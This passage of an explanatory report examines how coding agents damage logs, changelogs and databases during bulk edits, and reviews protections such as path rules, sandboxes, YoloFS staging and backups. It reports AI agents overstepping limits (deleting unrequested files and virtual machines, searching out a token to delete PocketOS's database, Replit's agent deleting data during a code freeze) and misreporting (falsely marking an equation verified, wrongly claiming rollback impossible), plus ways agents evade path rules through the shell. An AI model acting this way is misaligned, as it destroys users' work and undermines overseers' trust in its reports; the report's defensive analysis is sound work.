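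More serious damage depended on the type of task. When agents wrote a function, they almost never deleted a file without being asked (0.5% of tasks at most) and rarely changed unrelated files (3.2% at most). The file-handling tasks included moving a function to another file and updating every file that referred to it, which is a small bulk edit. On these tasks, smolagents and OpenHands deleted files without being asked in 8.0% to 24.0% of cases, depending on the model, and changed unrelated files in 1.0% to 21.5%. They also altered the text of the function itself in 10.5% to 38.0%. The models in these runs (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-Coder-30B) are now old, so the rates are historical. The difference between the two kinds of task will probably last longer, because an agent that moves content between files has more opportunities to lose or change it.

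Do and colleagues also tried giving agents written guidelines on common misbehaviors and special-purpose tools for risky operations. This cut misbehavior by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands, and the agents completed more tasks.

The best evidence on extra edits by newer models comes from Goel, Steenhoek and Hu's *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026). They took 7,660 successful patches (sets of changes) that 18 models produced in GitHub's Copilot CLI. For each patch, they undid one block of changes at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

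On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer who had solved the same problem. Most of the extra edits were harmless or useful. Test files made up 61% of them and documentation 13%, and the tests that agents added found 68.1% of deliberately planted bugs, compared with 45.6% for the projects' existing tests. Code made up 21% of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified and 58% on DeepSWE, which has longer tasks.

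On SWE-bench Verified, about 11% of the blocks of code in agents' patches were unneeded. Human developers left a similar share, slightly more by this measure and slightly less by a stricter one. But 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed how the program behaves, for instance by hiding an error that it used to report. When the researchers asked agents to check their own changes, the agents found only 36% of the unneeded code.

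This method separates necessary code from surplus code well, but it can't detect damage to records. If an agent fixes a bug and also rewords an old changelog entry, the tests pass with or without the new wording, so the method counts the edit as extra documentation, just as it would a helpful paragraph added to the user guide. The tasks are also bug fixes and new features, which give an agent little reason to edit a folder of old results.

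The study of logging by Ouatiti and colleagues is closer to records in one respect, because it covers the code that writes them. Agents were fairly restrained. In 45 of 77 projects, they changed logging code in a smaller share of their pull requests than human developers did. But according to the study's summary, they failed to comply with logging requests 67% of the time, which matches 10 failures among 15 requests in task descriptions. The compliance rate was no higher for detailed requests (3 of 11) than for vague ones (2 of 4).

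Those numbers are too small to support a general rate. Agents also followed only 3 of 36 requests to add logging in projects' standing instruction files, but some agents may never have loaded the files. The results seem to conflict with those of Qu and colleagues, who found that a written statement of scope worked very well. This is probably because their statement was part of a short prompt about a single task and said what the agent could touch. A general rule in a separate file is easier to miss, especially in a long session. This suggests that old logs are better protected if the request itself names them, though Zhong and colleagues found 38 cases of ignored instructions, so it is risky to rely on that alone.

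### OpenAI's tests and training

AI developers publish some of the results of their own tests in system cards, which are safety reports on new models. OpenAI introduced a test for destructive actions with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's coding models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user edited files while the model was working. An agent that finds an unexpected change may undo it as a mistake, erasing the user's work.

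OpenAI responded with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results on tasks. During the tasks, a second model acted as a user and made conflicting edits, and the coding model earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to its harness for the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. The new test measured whether the model preserved the user's changes and avoided destructive actions.

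By July 2026 OpenAI had dropped the extra cautious instructions and relied on training instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for a test of whether the model avoids overwriting user changes and data planted in its environment. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
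| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If the score is a share of tasks, as seems likely, GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote something it should have kept in about one task in six. The planted changes make the tasks deliberately difficult, so the rate in everyday use should be much lower. The smaller and cheaper models did worse, which matters for bulk edits because people may well choose a cheap model for a job that looks like simple search and replace.

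A second study in the same card used past coding sessions from inside OpenAI. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the sessions from their opening parts, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring model then rated the results for misbehavior. Sol reached the second-highest severity level more often than GPT-5.5 did. That level covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. OpenAI says the absolute rates remain low. It attributes such behavior to eagerness to finish and a habit of treating anything the user has not clearly forbidden as allowed. This habit is a serious risk in bulk edits because few people think to forbid changes to old logs.

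In one incident from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). When Sol could not find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped their running programs and removed folders of work. It later acknowledged that some uncommitted work might be lost. In another incident, Sol changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. Nobody had asked for that statement, and a later reader would believe the work had been done.

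The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases outside OpenAI. These users had given the model full access to their computers without a sandbox, an isolated area that limits which files a program can reach. The model mishandled a setting that holds a folder's location and erased the user's whole home folder. OpenAI called this an honest mistake and said it was extremely rare. A home folder usually contains a person's projects along with their logs and Git histories, so one such error can delete both a record and its backup.

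OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, when working in browsers and office software. A few days after publication, the company added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

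### Whether better models will solve the problem

These results could mean that the problem is going away. Astra's flags fell by half in about two months. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did the designated harm on 56% of tasks, compared with 72% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI has shown that developers can train directly against one form of the behavior. Developers also have commercial reasons to continue, because customers dislike losing files.

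Progress has not been steady, however. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and staying within the user's intent, although it was more capable. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence, which also makes agents useful on long tasks, was part of the reason. Goel and colleagues found no relation between how many SWE-bench Verified tasks a model solved and how much unneeded code it left, but on DeepSWE the more successful models tended to leave more (a correlation of −0.59). Switching to a better model also does not change the permissions or approval settings of the harness it runs in.

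It is also unclear how far training an agent to preserve one kind of content protects other kinds. OpenAI rewarded its model for keeping edits that a user made during the session. A recent edit strongly suggests that somebody cares about the text, but an old log line gives no such sign. If the line contains the exact phrase the user wants to replace, an agent that keeps all of the user's own edits can still mistake it for part of the task and rewrite it.

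None of the headline figures above measures how often agents alter historical records. The tests count deleted files, forbidden actions, reworded descriptions, surplus code and overwritten user edits. Chen and colleagues come closest with their tasks about logs, but they group wiped entries with other faults. A direct test would not be hard to design. The tester could fill a project with both current settings and dated results, ask the agent to rename something everywhere, and count how many dated lines changed.

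In the meantime, an invented rate can show how damage adds up over a year. Suppose the research group has ten people who each give an agent 20 tasks a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 50,000 tasks a year. If the agent damages a record in one task out of 10,000, the group can expect five damaged records a year. The chance of at least one damaged record in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of damage per task.

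| Chance of damage per task | Expected cases in a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 39% |

The second row shows the result if a model halves the rate, which is about the improvement OpenAI reports for serious misbehavior between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The group would still be almost certain to lose something within a year. Even with a tenfold improvement, the chance of at least one damaged record over three years is 78%. If people hand over ten times as many tasks because the models are better, the expected number of damaged records goes back to five a year.

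The formula assumes that each task carries the same independent risk. Cases would probably cluster in projects where logs and settings share a folder, so some groups would have many and others none. A single case can also involve many changes, as when the learning-rate edit changed 36 log lines in one operation. Most importantly, unnoticed damage accumulates from year to year.

Low rates over many tasks therefore seem the better description of what to expect. Better models clearly help, but they reduce only part of the risk. An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 could arise if one task in 200 is a bulk edit that reaches a folder with records in it, and the agent changes those records in one such edit out of 50. A more careful model lowers the second rate, but the first depends on where the group keeps its records and which folders its agents can write to.

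## Keeping records out of a bulk edit

People can keep records out of a bulk edit in several ways, from telling the agent in the request not to change them to storing them where it cannot write. The stronger protections take more work to set up, and nearly all of them require someone to identify the records first.

### Instructions and excluded paths

The simplest limit is a sentence in the request, such as "change the learning rate in the settings, but leave the logs of finished runs alone". It takes almost no effort to write, and it can separate live content from records line by line, which the stronger limits do badly. But agents sometimes ignore instructions, and harnesses sometimes drop them from long sessions, so such an instruction only makes damage less likely.

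A written rule is easier to follow when it refers to a location. Tenzir's *Maintain a changelog* describes a tool that keeps each changelog entry in its own file. New entries go into a folder called "unreleased", and the release command moves them to a folder for that version under "releases". Tenzir treats everything under "releases" as immutable, because copies may already exist on GitHub, in package registries and in other people's documentation. An agent that has something to add writes a new entry, and it may fix a severe defect in an old one only if the user explicitly asks. The agent can tell from the folder whether an entry belongs to a release, without interpreting its text.

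The tool doesn't seem to enforce the rule, though. Its validator looks for problems such as missing metadata, duplicate entries and misplaced files, but its listed checks don't include edits to released entries. The rule also applies only to agents, and other software can alter a release too. Ten days after adding the rule, Tenzir fixed a fault that let Git move new entries into existing releases when developers merged long-lived branches. Git had apparently treated the emptied "unreleased" folder as renamed.

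Excluding a path is a firmer limit. The user can leave a folder out of the search, or set a rule in the harness that blocks its file-editing tools there. When Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses, only Claude Code and OpenCode let users write rules for particular paths, while Cursor had a best-effort blocklist. Any live content in an excluded folder goes out of date because the edit skips it.

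An agent can still get around these rules through the shell, and filtering shell commands by their text does not reliably prevent this. To block deletion alone, a filter would have to catch "rm", "unlink", "find -delete", Python's delete function and many others. Approval prompts can even widen an agent's access. In one example from the study, Codex tried to replace a word in a single file, and the prompt let the user choose not to be asked again about "sed -i", the command for replacing text in place. If the user accepts, a later replacement across a whole folder of logs may run without a prompt.

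### Tools that know a document's type

Agent Trace, an open-source document store first released in June 2026, gives each registered file one of five types. Permission to write to a file depends on its type and on whether the writer is the user, an agent or the tool itself.

| Type | User | Agent | The tool itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Allowed | Allowed | Denied |
| Context (a summary of the project's state) | Must confirm | Denied | Allowed |
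| Log | Must confirm | Denied | Allowed |
| Reference | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Scratch | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A find-and-replace command that followed this table would skip every log when an agent ran it. Agent Trace's command, implemented in *replace.rs*, nearly does this. It searches only registered documents and lists each matching file with its type. In a dry run, it stops there. Otherwise, it checks permission for each file, skips those for which permission is "denied", and replaces the text in the rest. The user can also limit the command to one type, such as plans.

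In version 0.1.0, however, the permission check doesn't protect any files. The command always checks the user's permissions, even when an agent runs it, and Agent Trace's table never denies the user permission. For a log, the check returns "requires confirmation", but the command skips a file only if the check returns "denied", so it rewrites the log without confirmation. It also records the user as the author of the change, so the history names the wrong author if an agent ran the command.

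The tool's ordinary write command checks the permissions of whoever is currently registered as the writer. The replace command needs the same check, and it should stop when a file requires confirmation. An agent would have to run the replace command from a shell, since the tool's changelog does not list it among the functions that agents can call directly. Until the developers fix the replace command, a user can do a dry run first and then limit the replacement to plans.

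### Renaming by program structure

Many code editors can rename something by parsing the program, working out which definition each name refers to, and changing only the references to that definition, rather than all matching text. If two functions each have their own variable called "rate", renaming one leaves the other alone. Log files also stay unchanged, because a line in a log does not refer to a definition in the code.

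Renaming one variable often requires renaming others. *CoRenameAgent* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that finds related names and changes them through the code editor IntelliJ IDEA. The agent defines the scope of a renaming with a pattern and a guard, which is a condition for applying the pattern. In the paper's example, a developer renames "duration" to "durationMillis" to show that its value is in milliseconds. The agent suggests the same change for another variable, whose value, 60, is in seconds. When the developer rejects the suggestion, the agent proposes a guard that limits the pattern to values in milliseconds, and the developer can edit or approve it.

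The researchers repeated 10 renamings from Apache Flink, an open-source project, in which developers had changed 185 names. Their tool reproduced 168 of these changes with 71% precision, so about three in ten of the names it changed were ones the developers had left alone. Claude Code reproduced 55 with 33% precision. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, since the researchers were testing their own tool on a single project. In a separate trial with five people, reviewing the suggestions took about a minute and a half per renaming.

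A guard would suit the learning-rate edit well. The pattern is "3e-4 to 1e-4", and the guard could be "only where the value controls future runs". But the tool handles names in code, and most of the difficulty with records is in other text. Suppose the research group renames "alder" to "birch" in this way. The editor correctly updates a function called "train_alder". The sentence "alder needs 16 GB of memory" in the user guide should also change, but "alder now trains twice as fast" in the notes for an old release should not. The editor leaves both alone because neither refers to a definition, so the guide goes out of date. Some editors offer to include comments and ordinary text in a rename, but then they match characters again and change both sentences.

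Structured logs have the same problem. A settings file and the saved log of a finished run may both contain a field called "learning_rate" with the value 3e-4. A program that understands the format can find the field in both, but the format does not show that only the settings file should change.

### Read-only files and separate storage

Read-only permissions apply to every program, including shell commands, but agents usually run with the user's own privileges, and the owner of a file can make it writable again. On Linux, marking a file as read-only does not even stop an ordinary find-and-replace with `sed -i`, which writes a new file and puts it in place of the old one. This requires permission to change the folder but not the file, so the folder has to be read-only as well, and both should belong to an account that the agent cannot use.

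A sandbox can keep records out of a bulk edit by giving the agent read-only access to the records folder. The main gap is that many harnesses offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and a user who agrees removes the protection for that command. Changing the limits is also inconvenient. Zhong and colleagues point out that Docker and Bubblewrap, two common sandboxing tools, set at launch which files are visible, so the user has to recreate the sandbox to change them.

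The strongest limit is to store records where the agent has no credential (a password or key) for writing. The group could run its training program under a separate account that sends each finished log to a storage service, and give the agent a read-only key. The agent then can't change the stored logs, however it runs a find-and-replace, unless it finds a key with write access on the machine.

This arrangement does not protect a log before the program sends it. An agent can alter the log first, or change the training code so that the program sends something else. If the agent starts training runs itself, they may inherit its privileges, so a separate service has to start them. The group also has to maintain the extra account and decide who may use it. People will probably keep local copies for convenience, and these are as easy to damage as before.

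### Checks before accepting a change

A script can test a bulk edit before anyone accepts it. The simplest test counts the matches in each folder before the edit runs. Someone who wants to change one setting expects a handful of matches, so 33 in a folder called "runs" is a clear warning. The test only helps if a person or an agent reads the count and asks why it is so high.

After the edit, the script can flag any file that has shrunk sharply. A threshold of 50% would have caught the shortened file of shortcut commands and the changelog that lost 11 entries. It would have missed the learning-rate edit, because "3e-4" and "1e-4" have the same length.

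To catch that kind of damage, the script has to compare the old lines with the new ones. Git can report how many lines a change adds and deletes in each file, and it counts an altered line as one deletion and one addition. A script that rejects any deletion in a record file therefore catches both altered and missing lines but still allows new entries. This suits changelogs, where new entries usually go at the top. The check does not stop someone from inserting a false entry among the old ones.

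Git's report omits ignored files, which often include logs. For a log that grows only at the end, the script can save the file's length and hash before the edit. Afterwards, it hashes the same number of bytes from the start of the file. If the hashes match, the old entries are unchanged and anything new comes after them.

Both tests also reject harmless changes such as tidied spacing. That matters little in a records folder, but some legitimate tools delete files there. When Tenzir's release command turns a release candidate (a trial version) into a final release, it removes the candidate's file from "releases". A check that rejects deletions in that folder would need an exception for this case, or it would block the company's own release process.

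The script and its list of record files should be stored where the agent cannot edit them, because a bulk edit can change them too. If the list contains the path "runs/alder" and an agent replaces "alder" with "birch" everywhere, the list now points to a folder that does not exist, and the real folder is no longer protected.

### The learning-rate edit step by step

Of the 40 matches for "3e-4", 4 were in code and settings and 36 were in logs. Suppose 1 of the 4 is in the training code and 3 are in settings files in the "config" folder, while 33 of the log matches are in the "runs" folder. The other 3 log matches are in "config/tuning-log.md", where a colleague noted the results of a few early runs. Nobody has labeled that file as a record.

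| Step | Code and settings (4) | Logs in "runs" (33) | Tuning log (3) | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for "3e-4" and count by folder | 4 | 33 | 3 | 40 |
| Exclude "runs" | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Keep only lines that set the learning rate in code and settings files | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Make the edit with "runs" read-only | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Compare every file with its earlier version | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

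The last two steps remove nothing here because the earlier ones worked. They matter if the agent skips the exclusions and runs "sed -i" over the whole project. If another account owns "runs", the read-only limit stops the 33 changes there. The 3 lines in the tuning log still change, and the comparison rejects them only if that file is on the list of records. If it isn't, the reviewer reads 7 changed lines instead of 40 and is more likely to notice that 3 of them describe finished runs.

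After the edit, a search for "3e-4" still finds 36 matches, as it should. Any automatic check for leftover text needs the same exclusions as the edit, or an agent will probably treat those 36 lines as unfinished work and change them.

### Mixed files and unlabeled records

Whole-file limits work poorly for files that mix records with current content, such as a README with installation commands and dated benchmark scores. A bulk edit that skips the README lets the commands go out of date, but one that includes it can change the scores. Agent Trace has the same problem because it gives each file a single type, and its dry run lists matching files but not the lines within them.

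The most reliable solution is to split the file. The group can move the dated scores into a results file in a protected folder and link to it from the README. Tenzir does much the same with its changelog, keeping each entry in its own file and moving it to another folder at release. Where splitting is impractical, the comparison script can check parts of a file. In an architecture decision record, it could accept a change to the line that begins "Status:" and reject changes to any other existing line. Each kind of document needs its own rule, so this is worth doing mainly for formats that a project uses often.

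Unlabeled records are harder to protect, and the default classification determines whether agents may change them. Agent Trace can scan a project and register its existing Markdown files, but it registers them all as scratch, which anyone may change. Agents may therefore edit an old Markdown log until somebody reclassifies it.

Listing the folders that the agent may edit is safer than listing those it may not, because the agent then can't reach a record that someone forgot to list. The edit will miss some live content, but this is usually the better mistake, since an outdated setting or web address tends to cause a visible failure that someone can fix later, while an altered log line may never be noticed. Neither list protects the tuning log, which sits in a folder that the agent has to edit.

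A script can look for such files before the edit. Useful signs include dates and run numbers near a match, and a Git history in which people have added lines but almost never changed them. These signs will produce false alarms and miss some records, so they are better for choosing what a person should review than for deciding what to edit.

### When limits get in the way

A serious objection to strict limits is that they block legitimate work, and people respond by turning them off. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. A poorly fitting sandbox contributed to the problems in 41 of the 290 reports, and the researchers found that repeated prompts to run without the sandbox pushed users to disable it altogether.

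The objection applies most strongly to limits on everything an agent does. A lock on the logs of finished runs should cause much less trouble, because few tasks require changing them. Some products keep some limits in place when users relax the others. The code editor Zed still applies a user's "always deny" and "always confirm" rules after the user turns on automatic approval. In Docker's agent tool, a rule in an individual agent's settings cannot override a general prohibition. Mistral AI's coding agent asks for permission before editing files that usually hold passwords, even if the user has permanently approved the editing tool. A team could protect its records folder in a similar way, although rules that match the text of shell commands can miss an equivalent command.

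Users can also decide on access when the need arises. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that can pause an agent when it tries to reach a path no rule covers, ask the user, and remember the answer. The resulting rule applies to the path, whichever command the agent uses. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less. YoloFS also lets users review changes together at the end, so the result does not isolate the effect of the access rules.

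Sometimes a record has to change, for example when the law requires the group to remove a customer's address from a log. A temporary exception is better than switching the protection off. Agent Trace has an unlock command that lets one kind of writer change one file, for 10 minutes by default. But the command does not check who is running it, and it always records that the user granted the exception. An agent with shell access could therefore unlock a log for itself, so only an account that the agent cannot use should be able to grant exceptions.

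## Staging, snapshots and backups

Limits on access sometimes fail, and some edits have to be made in files that also contain records. In either case, someone needs to be able to restore what was there before the edit. Staging makes this possible by keeping the agent's changes separate from the real files until someone accepts them. Snapshots let the agent change the files directly but save earlier versions as it works. Backups are copies stored elsewhere, ideally where whatever damages the originals can't reach them.

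Staging gives no protection after a reviewer accepts a bad change. Snapshots often miss certain kinds of change, and most software deletes them after a while. A backup lacks everything people entered after it was made.

### How YoloFS stages a change

YoloFS, the Linux file system that Zhong and colleagues built, combines staging with snapshots. It sits between the agent and the real files, and every command the agent runs goes through it, including shell commands. The agent sees an ordinary project that responds normally to its edits, but the real files stay as they were until the user commits the session. (In YoloFS, to commit means to apply the staged changes to the real files.)

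When the agent changes or creates a file, YoloFS keeps the contents in a separate store, under a number instead of a name. For each path the agent has affected, a map points to a numbered file in the store, to a real file elsewhere on the disk, or to nothing. Each time the map changes, YoloFS adds an entry to an append-only journal.

Suppose an agent in the research group's project renames "alder.log" to "birch.log" and then deletes "notes.txt".

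| Step | Files the agent sees | Real files on the disk | New journal entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the session | alder.log, notes.txt | alder.log, notes.txt | None |
| The agent renames the log | birch.log, notes.txt | alder.log, notes.txt | Rename, then a snapshot marker |
| The agent deletes the notes | birch.log | alder.log, notes.txt | Deletion, then a snapshot marker |
| The user commits | birch.log | birch.log | None |

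For the rename, YoloFS points "birch.log" to the real "alder.log" and "alder.log" to nothing, without copying the file. OverlayFS, a Linux file system that other projects have used for staging, copies a whole file to rename it, which is slow for large files. For the deletion, YoloFS points "notes.txt" to nothing. When the user reviews the session, a program replays the journal and lists one rename and one deletion. If the user rejects them, YoloFS clears the map, the store and the journal, and the disk still has both original files.

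By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal. If the agent later writes to a file it had changed before the marker, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. The agent can therefore undo the deletion above and keep the rename. When the agent goes back, YoloFS rebuilds the earlier map from the journal and adds another marker to record the rollback. The abandoned steps stay in the journal, so the user can still see what the agent tried. By contrast, a rollback in ZFS, a file system with built-in snapshots, discards everything after the chosen snapshot, including evidence of what went wrong.

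YoloFS lets only the user commit changes. It recognizes requests from the agent's processes and refuses any that would commit changes or alter the access rules.

The design covers files on one machine, so a command that the agent sends to another company's database takes effect immediately. Logs that are still growing may also be at risk. When an agent opens a log for writing, YoloFS copies it, and a commit later replaces the original with the copy. If a training run outside YoloFS adds lines to the original in the meantime, the commit would apparently erase them. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between concurrent sessions to other tools.

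### Whether agents notice the damage

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent that sees the effects of its own commands will undo harmful ones. They set up 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did damage. For example, a tool that should only check code for errors also deleted source files. In some projects the agent could read the script beforehand, and in others the harmful code was hidden behind several layers of scripts or inside a compiled program.

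Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it disassembled the compiled program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it received a list of changed files after each command and undid the damage in 8 tasks, without being told to look for anything suspicious. For instance, after the code-checking command, it said that deleting two files "seems unusual for a linting tool" and restored the previous snapshot.

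The agent accepted the damage in the remaining 3 tasks because the changes seemed to fit the goal. One script copied source code to a new location and deleted the original, which the agent took to be a normal part of publishing software. Another reset the project's settings during an installation, and a third reset them while supposedly fixing errors in them. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

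The agent undid the damage in 8 tasks, all of which involved deleted files or folders. It accepted the result in both tasks that only changed the contents of files. This is a tiny sample from one model, but it is a bad sign for historical records, because altering a log line doesn't delete any files either. In the learning-rate edit, the list of changes would show 3e-4 becoming 1e-4 in the logs. That matches the request, so an agent would probably conclude that the edit had worked.

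That leaves the user as the last check, with 40 similar changes to read. YoloFS at least shows all 40, including any in files that Git ignores. It would also have made it hard to miss the Antigravity accident, in which a script emptied about 54 source files.

### What other undo features cover

Git often has no old version of a run log to restore. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, ".git", which an agent with shell access can delete or overwrite.

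File systems with snapshots, such as ZFS and Btrfs, capture changes made by any program, including shell commands, and they cover ignored files as well. But a snapshot mixes the agent's changes with everyone else's, so rolling back a whole file system may discard a colleague's recent work. These file systems also store data in their own formats, so a group has to move its existing files before it can use them.

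Most coding tools have an undo feature, but its coverage varies widely. The shell is the biggest gap for bulk edits, because agents often make them with "sed -i". Anthropic warns that rewinding in Claude Code does not undo that command unless one of the agent's editing tools had also modified the file. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* has a similar warning for VS Code. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a more complete method, which saves the project to a separate Git repository after every edit and every command. According to IBM's *Checkpoints*, its coding tool Bob (not the agent Bob from the earlier cases) excludes logs from its checkpoints.

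| Tool | Changes made through the shell | Other gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Not restored | Most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) |
| VS Code | Not restored | Changes to databases and other outside services |
| IBM Bob | No checkpoint before a command runs | Logs, database files and anything Git ignores |
| Copilot CLI | Documentation conflicts | Files over 10 MB, and all files if one turn changes more than 500 |
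| Cline | Restored | Slow on very large projects |

A partial undo can be worse than none. Suppose Claude Code changes the settings files with its editing tool and the logs with "sed -i". Rewinding restores 3e-4 in the settings but leaves 1e-4 in the 36 log lines. A user who checks the settings may then assume that the rewind restored the logs too.

Copilot CLI can't undo its largest bulk edits because of its limit of 500 files. GitHub also gives two incompatible accounts of what a rewind does. In the first, a rewind restores only the files that Copilot changed and skips any that somebody has edited since. In the second, which GitHub repeats on another page, a rewind returns the whole workspace to its earlier state, undoing shell changes and the user's own edits and deleting every file created since. If the second account is right, a rewind would delete the log of a run that finished after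 the snapshot. GitHub adds on that other page that a rewind can't be undone, so users should copy new results out of the project before rewinding.

Restoring files can also erase the record of how they were damaged. When Copilot CLI and VS Code restore files, they remove the later part of the conversation, including the agent's tool calls. Claude Code, Cline and IBM Bob let the user restore the files and keep the conversation. Keeping the conversation is better after an accident, because it shows which command caused the damage and which files to check.

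Some tools keep snapshots only briefly or don't make them by default. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, deletes them when the session ends. Anthropic keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one, though users can extend this period. Nous Research's agent has snapshots turned off by default because they take up space and most users never roll back, according to *Checkpoints and /rollback*. When snapshots are on, the agent stores them in the user's home folder, so accidentally erasing that folder, as GPT-5.6 did in a few cases, would also destroy the snapshots.

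### Two deleted databases

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system when it ran into a mismatched credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, and searched for an access token that would let it do so. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it allowed any action on the account.

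The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment records, calendar entries and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up within the last three months were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them.

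Railway later recovered the original data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used.

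PocketOS could not have counted on this rescue. Another customer deleted a volume through the same interface on April 13, and in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a staff member replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, during which the user could cancel them. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to its programming interface and to backup deletions. But Railway's *Backups* still lists the rule that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Customers who want a copy to survive such a deletion need to keep it under a separate account, with a credential that the agent cannot find.

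The other case shows that data can be recoverable even when the agent says they are not. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company that hosts and builds software, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Lemkin's posts, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the agent said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, so the accounts differ slightly on the method but agree that the data were recovered.

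The agent had no good basis for its claim. The Stack points out that Replit's own documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost. After each accident, the user should check the current documentation or ask the hosting company, because the rules change. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now states that a rollback does not change databases by default and that restoring a live database is a separate procedure.

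### Merging an old copy with newer entries

Restoring a backup also removes every valid entry people made after its date. Rock Gym Pro, which makes software for climbing gyms, lists unintended bulk edits among the reasons a customer might need to restore a database. It warns that a restore is all-or-nothing, so staff have to save any later sales and check-ins and enter them again.

The research group would face the same problem if it backed up its log on Monday night, the agent made the learning-rate edit on Tuesday afternoon, and someone noticed on Friday.

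| Run | Finished | Monday's backup | Friday's log | Merged log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Last week | 3e-4, loss 2.10 | 1e-4, loss 2.10 | 3e-4, loss 2.10 |
| 22 | Last week | 1e-4, loss 2.31 | 1e-4, loss 2.31 | 1e-4, loss 2.31 |
| 23 | Tuesday morning | No entry | 1e-4, loss 2.08 | Rate uncertain, loss 2.08 |
| 24 | Thursday | No entry | 1e-4, loss 2.02 | 1e-4, loss 2.02 |

The group should first save a copy of Friday's log, because restoring Monday's backup over it would destroy the entries for runs 23 and 24. It can then compare the two versions by run number. If a run's entries differ, the backup is right unless somebody deliberately corrected that entry during the week. Run 24 finished after the edit, so its entry in Friday's log is sound.

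Run 23 is the hardest to restore because it finished after the backup but before the edit. Its only surviving entry is one that the agent may have changed. The learning rate could have been 3e-4 or 1e-4, and the group has to check another source, such as the training program's own output or an email about the run. PocketOS had a similar gap of three months, which Crane filled using payment records, calendars and emails. Such sources are rarely complete. A payment record shows who paid and how much, but it may not show which car the customer had reserved.

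Keeping the damaged version after a restore helps. Railway restores a backup to a new volume and keeps the old one, disconnected, so the user can still copy entries from it. PocketOS probably had to merge data a second time when its original database came back, because that database contained the missing three months but none of the bookings that firms had taken since the deletion.

The agent's run log can sometimes fill the gap. It usually contains the text of every edit the agent made with its editing tools, so a person or program can take the last good copy of a file and repeat the edits in order, stopping before the harmful one. The developer whose Git history shrank from 32 commits to 7 rebuilt it from Claude Code's logs. This works less well for shell commands, because the log contains the command but not the earlier contents of each file. But if the agent searched for "3e-4" before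 replacing it and the search printed the matching lines, the run log has the original text of all 36 log entries, including run 23. A search that printed only file names would not help, and some harnesses truncate long output.

### Noticing before the old copies expire

Every method here depends on someone finding the damage while a clean copy still exists. Railway makes backups on daily, weekly or monthly schedules and deletes each one after a fixed time. The last clean backup may already be some days old when the edit happens, which leaves less time to notice the damage before that backup is deleted.

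| Schedule | Railway keeps each backup for | Last clean backup expires after the edit in |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 5 to 6 days |
| Weekly | 27 days | 20 to 27 days |
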